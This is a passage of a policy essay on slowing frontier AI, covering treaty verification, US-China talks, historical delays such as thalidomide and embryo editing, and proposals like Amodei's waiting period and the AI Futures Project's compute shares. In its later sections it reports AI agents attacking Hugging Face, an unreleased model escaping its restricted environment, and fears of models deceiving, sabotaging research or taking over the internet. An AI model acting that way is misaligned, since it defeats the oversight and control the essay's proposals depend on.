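MIRI's draft treaty would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips. That would let them, and perhaps their governments, learn much about a rival's most valuable technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and hope that devices inside the chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections. But countries may never agree to a treaty that starts with the most intrusive method.

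Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, expects some states to refuse the invasive monitoring that a ban on autonomous weapons would need, as the Soviet Union refused it for nuclear energy in the 1940s. He argues that bans on biological and chemical weapons were easier to agree on partly because some powerful countries thought those weapons less useful than others they had. Advanced AI looks more like the nuclear case. For autonomous weapons, Trager instead proposes letting a few powerful states keep the technology and prevent its spread. Applied to AI, this would not limit the developers whose work most worries the signatories of the letter.

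States sometimes change their minds about inspectors. The Soviet Union accepted them on its missile bases in 1987, after decades of refusal, and Iran accepted close inspection in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. Governments could also copy the 1963 test ban compromise and begin by limiting what they can check from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. Companies could spread their work over smaller ones, much as the superpowers moved their tests underground, but this would be slower and more expensive.

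### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Xiao (2026) reports in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, the first since May 2024. After the two presidents met in Washington in September, their governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither limits AI development. On 8 September Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

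His argument assumes that nobody could check a Chinese promise to pause, or that China would never make one. But Chinese state television set conditions for talks instead of refusing them. It wanted the two sides to separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and the United States to prove, with outside audits, that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States is already close to meeting the second condition. That seems generous, since Illinois law does not require the audits it cites until 2028, and the federal government's own testing arrangements are secret.

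Little more had emerged by the end of November. Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer made the decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

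The incident channel avoids the problem of access because each government decides what to report, but for the same reason it cannot show that either is keeping to a limit. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Setting up the channel could still help, because officials would learn more about what their own companies were running, and they would need to know that before they could promise another government anything about it.

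## Cases in which a delay changed the terms of use

A limit on a technology can hold for years without changing how people use the technology once the limit ends. In other cases, the terms of use have changed by then, so that only some people may use the technology, or only for some purposes or under supervision.

Outcomes differed widely after delays to a sleeping pill, genetically modified crops, experiments that make microbes more dangerous, and the editing of human embryos. In each case it matters who delayed what and for how long, what people did in the meantime, and how the later terms compared with those first offered. The delay may also have had little to do with the change in terms.

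### Thalidomide in the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill in 1957. Companies soon sold it in 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that the company hoped to sell it without a prescription and recommended it for problems ranging from alcoholism to poor schoolwork.

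Merrell's application to sell thalidomide went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the Food and Drug Administration a month earlier. The law then let a company start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Kelsey recalled in an FDA oral history that her supervisors expected the review to be easy because the drug was a sleeping pill. She and two colleagues each found faults in the application. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies, and animals absorbed so little of the drug that their good health was weak evidence of its safety. Whenever Merrell sent more data, the reviewers could declare the application incomplete and hold it for another 60 days.

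Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about patients who developed painful nerve damage after taking thalidomide for some time. She then asked how the drug might affect a fetus exposed to it for up to nine months. Merrell had no adequate data and would not run a study, but it offered to warn pregnant women on the label not to take the pill. The FDA was still not satisfied on 30 November 1961, when Merrell reported that the German company was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, 18 months after submitting it.

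Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA traced 17 cases in the United States, and in about half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Most of the other mothers had received it from Merrell, which had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors while its FDA application was pending. The company called this a clinical trial, but it told some of the doctors that they didn't need to bother much with records.

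A rough calculation suggests that the refusal spared hundreds or thousands of American babies. In West Germany, thalidomide harmed several thousand of the roughly four million babies born while it was on sale, or about one in a thousand. Without Kelsey's objections, Merrell could have sold the drug for about a year before the German withdrawal. Americans had some 4.3 million babies a year, so at the German rate about 4,000 would have been harmed. American doctors might have adopted the drug more slowly, but even a tenth of that number is far more than the 17 who were harmed.

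The decisive evidence against thalidomide came from countries that had not delayed its sale. Kelsey described her objections about pregnancy as largely theoretical, and without the news from Germany the FDA might well have approved the drug with Merrell's warning label. The label would have protected some babies but not all, because a single dose can cause defects before a woman knows she is pregnant.

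The American refusal could also have helped the Germans. A German investigator, H. Weicker, wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen more of these deformities. Only the centre in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, said it had. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on sale in the United States, so he took the low American numbers as evidence that the drug was safe. Had he known that it was not on sale there, he could have taken the same numbers as evidence against it. A country that delays a technology can serve as a comparison group for the others, provided they know about the delay.

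The scandal also changed the rules for every other drug. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to strengthen drug regulation had been losing momentum until he told the press about thalidomide in July 1962. Congress then passed it unanimously. The new law and the regulations that followed required proof that a drug works, and made companies send the FDA their safety evidence before testing a drug on people and doctors obtain patients' consent. Kelsey's refusal reduced the number of American children harmed before the reform, but it did not cause the reform, because Congress would probably have passed a similar law after an American disaster.

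In the 1960s doctors found that thalidomide relieved a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. In one Venezuelan trial, patients improved in 92 percent of treatment courses with thalidomide and 27 percent with a placebo. American leprosy patients received the drug as an experimental treatment for over 20 years, but supplies were unreliable, and their hospital often had to prepare doses from imported powder. No company had FDA approval to sell thalidomide until Celgene received it in July 1998.

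*Supervisory Review of NDA 20-785* (Woodcock, 1998) lists the terms of thalidomide's approval. Only registered doctors could prescribe the drug, and only registered pharmacies could supply it, at most 28 days' worth at a time. Every patient had to join a registry and complete regular surveys. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take pregnancy tests before starting, weekly for the first month and at least monthly after that (FDA, 1998). Men had to use condoms. The FDA could withdraw approval if the restrictions failed, and it planned to inspect the programme within three months.

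These terms were far stricter than the pregnancy warning Merrell had offered, but most of the 36 years between the two contributed little to them. By 1971 researchers had good evidence that thalidomide helped leprosy patients. The FDA used its power to restrict a drug's distribution for the first time in this case, and *S.T.E.P.S*, a description of the programme, explains that Celgene drew partly on experience with other dangerous drugs. In 2008 the European Union, where thalidomide had been on sale until the disaster, approved it for a blood cancer with a similar programme to prevent pregnancies. Regulators therefore set strict terms because they knew what the drug did, whether or not they had refused it early on.

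### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in October 1998, although no official document created the moratorium. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Companies continued to apply, but their applications stalled.

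In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's de facto moratorium on genetically modified (GM) products, accusing the EU of protecting its own farmers. The EU answered that it needed the time to gather data from companies and decide how to update its rules (Our World Is Not for Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*). American industry groups put their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*.

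The trade panel reported in September 2006 that a general moratorium had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003. According to InforMEA's summary, the five governments or the European Commission had maintained it through their actions and omissions. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay approvals and objected to the delay. It also found that several countries' bans on products the EU had already approved lacked a proper scientific basis. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

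By then the EU had its new rules, which took full effect in April 2004. Before the moratorium, food needed a label only if tests could detect modified DNA or protein in it. Under the new rules, oil pressed from GM soybeans needs a label even if no test can tell it from other oil, and companies must keep records of where GM ingredients came from and where they went. Approvals expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

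GM approvals restarted in May 2004 with a sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta that Europeans could import and eat but not grow. Only one other product had followed by mid-2005 (GMWatch, *WTO decision delayed by complexities of GM issue*, 2005). The Commission assured the public that there would be no flood of GM products, whatever the trade panel decided.

GM planting did not expand much either. European farmers have grown only one GM crop on any significant scale, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the moratorium. Even at its peak around 2013, it covered under 2 percent of the EU's maize area, mostly in Spain. The EU approved a GM potato for starch in 2010, but its maker stopped selling it in Europe two years later. In 2015 the EU allowed governments to ban planting without giving a safety reason, and more than half of them did.

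The moratorium produced the labelling and tracing rules. The five governments had made them a condition of further approvals, and the Commission had proposed them in 2001, two years before the trade complaint. It is less clear that the moratorium caused the lack of planting. Many European consumers already distrusted GM food, partly because of the mad cow disease scandal of the 1990s, and the governments that blocked approvals in 1999 could have discouraged planting in other ways. But the moratorium gave opponents several more years before any new crop had growers or sellers to defend it, which is the opposite of the entrenchment Collingridge feared.

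More evidence would not have settled the dispute. American farmers grew GM crops throughout, and studies of the approved ones found no special danger to people who ate them. But some Europeans objected to large seed companies or to the effect on organic farms, and feeding trials could not resolve those objections. Labels let shoppers choose whether to buy GM food, but meat and milk from animals fed GM crops need no label. This is a large exception, because the EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year for animal feed, most of it GM.

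### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new abilities. In 2011 two research teams changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of the work hoped to learn which wild viruses to watch, but critics feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and said the pause would last until it adopted a new policy. Its biosecurity advisory board and the National Academies held public meetings, and in 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

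In January 2017 the White House issued guidance for government departments on how to review such work. ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies* explains that any department that set up a suitable review could lift its own pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published its review process that December, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the agency's pause after 38 months. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), HHS was the only department to develop such a process. The pause therefore formally continued in the other departments.

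Before 2014, NIH funded these experiments after ordinary scientific review, with an extra check for some bird flu work. Under the new process, a group of officials weighed the risks and benefits of any project that could reasonably be expected to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic virus before NIH funded it. The process applied to very few projects, so the change was smaller than it should have been. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four, and NIH had already funded two of them before the pause.

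CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that most experts welcomed the process at the start, but that some thought it left key questions open, such as how scientists should publish dangerous results. In 2023 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, criticised HHS for not explaining what it meant by "reasonably anticipated", the test that decided whether a project needed review. The advisory board, which had earlier wanted extra oversight for only a small share of the research, now found the definitions too narrow. It also wanted to end exemptions for vaccine development and the monitoring of wild viruses.

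A much larger change came from outside this process, after the Covid-19 pandemic started a bitter dispute about whether the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to halt funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a new policy within 120 days, but they took more than 14 months. The policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a microbe spread more easily or evade the immune system. It also bans funding for reviving extinct pathogens, such as the 1918 flu virus, and for making "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms.

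Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that the new rules could apply to any biological agent, while the old ones relied mainly on lists of agents. A board independent of the agencies that fund the research reviews borderline cases. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, since a ban would take an act of Congress.

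In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long opposed such experiments, welcomed the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has also long wanted stricter oversight, but he told reporters that the wording was so uncertain that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat, so most of those projects seem unlikely to pose a pandemic risk.

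The pause of 2014 to 2017 led to a new procedure that changed little. The later ban followed a pandemic and a change of government, though the pause may have contributed by giving officials a vocabulary and a list of worrying experiments. Apart from a commissioned assessment that had to rely on sparse accident records, nobody used the three years to find out how likely an accident was or what the experiments had contributed to vaccines. When the debate resumed, both sides were about as uncertain as before.

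### Editing human embryos

In 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to change the genes of human embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. They used embryos that could not develop into babies. That December an international meeting in Washington declared that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Paul Berg, who had organised the pause on gene splicing, was among the scientists who had called for restraint earlier that year.

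The meeting had no binding authority, and it did not settle who would decide when society had reached agreement. In the same month the United States Congress barred the FDA from considering any application to use edited embryos in a pregnancy, and it has renewed the ban every year since.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Scientists condemned him, partly because CRISPR's cuts can cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

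China's guidelines had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos since 2003 but carried no criminal penalty, so the court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, anyone in China who implants an edited embryo can go to prison, for up to seven years in the most serious cases. In 2024 the government also issued ethical guidelines against clinical research on changes that children could inherit. The 2015 call for restraint had not stopped He, and his experiment led to the stricter law.

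Researchers meanwhile improved the tools by treating people who were already born. Base editing, a newer form of CRISPR, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Doctors first used it in 2022, on a British teenager with leukaemia. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies in which scientists used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved, said that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos "was a non-starter". Other scientists warned that serious obstacles remain, and 70 countries forbid it.

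Several companies want to go further. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics in New York, which uses stem cells from donated embryos to test whether its tools can safely correct inherited diseases. Preventive, in San Francisco, does similar work. Cathy Tie, who runs Origin, previously co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that some of the roughly 100 people at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley wanted to make future children smarter and stronger as well as healthier.

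The safety research that the 2015 meeting asked for has made progress, mainly because the same tools can treat patients. Nobody has taken charge of the meeting's other condition, social agreement. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Berg proposed a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years, during which countries would discuss the question. In 2025 three gene-therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium. Governments adopted neither. Waiting does little harm to most families, because couples who carry a genetic disease can often have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. It does more harm to the few couples whose embryos would all be affected.

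### Why the outcomes differed

The table shows how the cases compare on four features that might explain the results.

| | Thalidomide | GM crops | Gain-of-function | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named task | Show that the drug was safe | Write labelling and tracing rules | Write a funding policy | Solve safety problems, reach social agreement |
| Body with power to decide | FDA | EU, but divided governments could stall it | HHS, for its own funding only | None |
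| Evidence in time | Yes, from abroad | Yes, but it missed many objections | Very little | On safety, only recently |
| End date | 60 days, renewable | None | None | None |
| Result | Much stricter terms | Stricter terms for imports, near-ban on planting | Little change, then a partial ban | Near-ban |

Giving officials a specific task was not enough to make a delay succeed. Officials completed their tasks in both the crop and gain-of-function cases, but those tasks were to write rules, which can be weak or leave the main disagreement unresolved. Kelsey's task was to find out a fact about a drug, and once it was known, regulators in different countries reached similar conclusions.

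Having a body that could approve a technology as well as refuse it made a large difference. The FDA refused thalidomide in 1960, then accepted it in 1998 for patients who needed it, because by then the agency could set conditions on its use and enforce them. The gene-splicing pause ended similarly, when NIH turned the scientists' advice into guidelines that it later relaxed. European approvals of genetically modified crops needed the support of governments that disagreed about more than safety, so better labels helped importers more than growers.

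None of the four cases had a fixed end date, so they cannot show whether one would have helped. The 60-day limit on reviewing thalidomide came closest. It forced the reviewers to give Merrell specific objections each time, but it meant that an inattentive official could have let the drug through. In the gain-of-function case, the government's 2025 order set a deadline for writing the new policy but none for the suspended projects. Officials missed the deadline, and the researchers bore the consequences. A date alone is unlikely to be enough. In 1958 the nuclear powers initially agreed to stop testing for a year, then continued the pause without a treaty until the Soviet Union resumed testing.

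In three of the cases, the strictest rules came soon after a disaster or scandal. Congress acted on drugs after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, China on embryos after He Jiankui's announcement, and Washington on dangerous microbes after Covid-19. This suggests that the disasters and scandals changed the terms more than the passage of time did. Holding back was most valuable for thalidomide, because Americans could learn from a disaster that mostly happened elsewhere. A country that abstains from experiments on pandemic viruses would still share the harm if an accident in another country caused a pandemic.

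Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and people disagree about which outcomes were better. A French shopper who wants to avoid GM food may like the European rules, while a farmer losing maize to insects may not. A near-ban is easier to defend when the benefits are small, as they still are for embryo editing. If base editing becomes safe enough to help couples who have no alternative, the American ban will be harder to justify. It forbids the FDA to review applications, so even a company with convincing evidence could not get the kind of tightly restricted approval that Celgene received in 1998 unless Congress changed the law.

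## Proposals to slow frontier AI by a year or two

When an open letter called for a six-month pause on powerful AI models in 2023, Dario Amodei thought it made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the models of that period to make AI safer to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently on their own and had little capacity for deception. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spend it on alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend).

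He changed his mind in the summer of 2026 because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, because otherwise nobody could check the promises made in the later steps. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, with government support where the law makes cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not ask anyone to stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time gained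 to run the companies more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside models and test them for longer.

### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined an American law to slow frontier AI. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and two kinds of limit on pace. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model they found too dangerous.

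One of the limits would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. If each generation depends on help from the one before, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year. A company that needs six months to build a model would lose at most three months per generation, and probably less, because its staff could keep working with the older model. If AI could build its own successor in a week, the rule would cut 52 generations a year to about four. The wait would therefore cause little delay unless development sped up dramatically, which is what worries Amodei.

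The other limit would require companies to meet safety standards before moving past set levels of capability. OpenAI published a similar idea a few hours later. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes the idea's two principles. The first is a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety techniques improve. The second is proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it.

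OpenAI favors measuring capability with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other tests. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

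### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project suggests that the American government begin with a simple rule and adopt better ones as it learns to enforce them. The simplest, which the group sees only as a stopgap, is a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

The second option sets minimum shares, for example 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for building stronger models, while companies keep most of their revenue. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary research, so the group would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then pay the full cost of work that also helped its competitors. However, companies may keep their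 best methods out of published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to the newest models. The group therefore suggests starting the safety share at about 5 percent and raising it once the rules work.

Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy data generated by AI. Otherwise a friendly customer could do part of the training work and send back the results.

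The third option limits companies to older models for AI research, for example those trained at least nine months earlier. Like Amodei's waiting period, it has the largest effect if AI would otherwise speed up its own development, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to oppose it. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or pass its aims to its successor. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one, which gives everyone else more time to adapt.

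The fourth option is a cap on risk, perhaps 1 percent a month for each company, as judged by outside assessors. It rewards a company for anything that makes its work safer, including expensive monitoring, a safer design or the withdrawal of a model that misbehaves. The group considers this the best option if governments can implement it well. But if three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30 percent. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group's 1 percent comes from an example in which good policy lowers the total risk to about 40 percent, spread over three companies, while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group thinks even this limit might be extremely difficult to meet during such rapid change.

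### Limits that start only at a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less convinced that a slowdown will be necessary. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) find good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much weaker evidence about how much this will speed up progress. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration.

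They therefore propose that experts first identify which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, defences or wider use of existing AI. Progress under this rule might still be much faster than it is today. The rule cannot work until someone sets the thresholds, and Fist and colleagues leave that to later analysis. In the meantime they recommend 23 preparatory measures, including at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing.

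| Proposal | What companies must do | What inspectors must observe | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all chips to serve customers | That no chips train or improve models | Preparing better rules |
| Minimum shares | Reserve chips for customers and safety research | How companies use their chips, and what they publish | Safety research |
| Older models for research | Wait about nine months before using a model for AI research | Which models do research work | Public adaptation, less chance of sabotage |
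| Monthly risk cap | Stay below a set risk | The risk itself, as assessors judge it | Whatever lowers the risk most |
| Amodei's waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days between generations | Which models help to build their successors | Testing and safeguards |
| Institute for Progress thresholds | Move resources out of risky research past a threshold | How far companies have automated research, and how risky it is | Safety, defences, wider use of AI |

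The proposals differ on when to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow development sharply once AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would begin now, while others think an early start would bring little or no benefit. They agree that governments should test mild slowdowns immediately, partly because officials who wait for the milestone may change their minds or recognise it too late.

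### How much time a rival allows

The United States could adopt any of these rules without China's consent, but its lead limits how long it could keep them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese companies learn from American ones, both by training their models on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, and by using American algorithms. If China took 12 months to close a gap of four to eight, it would be progressing at a third to two thirds of its usual speed.

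A leader that slows down instead of stopping keeps its lead for longer, but doesn't necessarily delay its own progress by more. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of China, and China's speed falls steadily as they slow down, reaching half its usual speed if they stop. If the Americans work at half speed, China works at three quarters of its usual speed and catches up in 24 months. By then the Americans have done 12 months' work, so their progress is 12 months late. A complete halt would cause the same delay, because China would catch up in 12 months.

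On these figures, the United States alone could gain about one year, and only by using up its whole lead. If it kept a three-month lead, the delay would shrink to six months. The second of Amodei's two years therefore depends on China slowing down too, or on measures that lengthen the lead. The AI Futures Project also expects a purely American slowdown to gain about a year, and thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

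### A risk ceiling and a deadline together

Governments might want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will not exceed the lead. Gan tests whether they can keep both promises in the 18-month scenario, where full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is a hazard of about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or 1.6 percent each, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late.

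Without safety research, the last and strongest model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If developers used every chip for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the research would take at least 17.2 months. That fits within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus the 12-month delay).

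The learning would not fit within 30 months if safety research were much less productive. At 0.57 times the assumed productivity, it would take all 30 months. Below that, no rule could meet both promises, whether it used a pause, a slowdown or a different order of work. Productivity would actually have to be higher than 0.57 times the assumed level, because a developer that used all its chips for safety research for 30 months would have none left to build anything.

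Gan then describes a rule that would work, in which the developer first uses all its chips for safety research for a year. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level, and at that level the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Whether any rule would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level is an open question.

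Under this rule, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, but a company with no sales might struggle to buy so many chips. If productivity were known to be at the assumed level, a learning period of 7.5 months would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

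The minimum productivity also depends on the length of the lead. With the same ceiling, it rises from 0.57 to 0.78 if the government can delay for only four months, and falls to 0.41 if an agreement with China allows 24 months. Cutting the ceiling in half requires one more halving of the hazard, which adds 2.9 months of learning and raises the minimum to 0.67.

The assumed productivity of research still rests on the AI Futures Project's guess of a 40 percent risk, not on measurement. If research turns out to be much less productive, the government cannot keep both its schedule and its risk limit. Allocating fixed shares of computing power would keep development on schedule but let the risk rise, while enforcing the limit would lengthen the delay. The AI Futures Project would let its limit loosen if China sped up, so in practice it would keep the schedule and give up the limit.

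### If rivals carry on

Scott Bessent objected that the United States cannot pause because China won't. The American lead partly answers this objection, since the United States does not need China to stop for the first year. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. But in Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so speeding up late would put the fastest work at the most dangerous stage.

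A better reply is that American AI companies cannot reliably keep out hackers who work for a foreign government. If the companies raced to build much stronger systems, China might soon have copies. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when those systems are built. Better security also makes a delay more useful against anyone else who might steal a model.

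Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and with measures against theft and distillation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The measures that help the United States gain the first year may therefore make it harder to reach the agreement needed for a second.

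### Progress stored up during a pause

During a pause, companies may also build up progress that they release as soon as it ends. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate training data in advance, and that their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. During a long international pause, countries would also accumulate chips they could not use for AI development. In Gan's earlier result, a 12-month pause can delay the technology by only about five months if computing power keeps growing.

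Elon Musk's version of a slowdown would build up even more unreleased capabilities. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would give software companies and governments time to prepare, but it would do nothing about dangerous models inside the companies. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) traces OpenAI's August pause to an unreleased model that escaped its restricted environment.

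Minimum shares reduce this problem because some development continues every month, so less is waiting when the rule ends. Gan's rule instead holds the developer to its original schedule after the year of learning and puts the extra chips into safety research. A pause is most likely to lead to a burst of development if the rule expires and nothing limits the pace afterwards. This danger is greater with an international agreement because any country could leave, and the AI Futures Project suggests a deterrent it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

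### The cost of government power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", object that restricting its development would take extraordinary government powers. They think this would concentrate control of AI in a few hands, and that the danger is too uncertain to justify such restrictions. They would rather make society better able to withstand AI's harms.

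The objection is strongest against long restrictions. Helen Toner has pointed out that a government trying to keep an ability out of everyone's hands for decades would have to watch more and more people as the ability became cheaper. MIRI's draft treaty, with its limit of 16 advanced chips outside monitored buildings, already requires very wide powers. Slowing a few American companies for a year requires much less, mainly auditors inside those companies, protection for whistleblowers and penalties for lying.

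Even these powers could be abused. The AI Futures Project admits that a risk cap would give officials a way to punish a company they disliked, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Minimum shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company and violations are easier to prove. Fist and colleagues recommend that governments avoid creating any regulator that is likely to be misused. They argue that doing nothing is also politically risky, since public anger after an AI disaster could lead to crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres.

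### Pauses that waste the time

Bostrom favors a short pause late in development but warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause can also fall short because nobody uses it for safety research. Gan assumes that companies using every chip to serve customers during a pause would still learn about safety from the models in use, but only half as fast as usual. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause spent this way at the start of the scenario would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 57 percent. If the freed chips went to safety research instead, the chance would fall to 15 percent.

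This weighs against the AI Futures Project's first option, which has the companies spend everything on customers. The group recognises this weakness and would prefer to include a minimum for safety research, but thinks this would complicate the rule. So it wants companies and the government to test a safety share of 5 to 20 percent now, and to choose auditors before anyone needs them.

Bostrom also worries that the people in charge may always prefer to wait a little longer, and preparation does not address this. A fixed end date would prevent it, but companies would then restart whether or not the safety work had succeeded. Amodei's thresholds tie further progress to evidence of safety, which avoids an arbitrary date but could delay progress indefinitely if the evidence never arrived. A rule could combine the two by setting a date on which the limits lapse unless the government justifies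 renewing them.

### Responses so far

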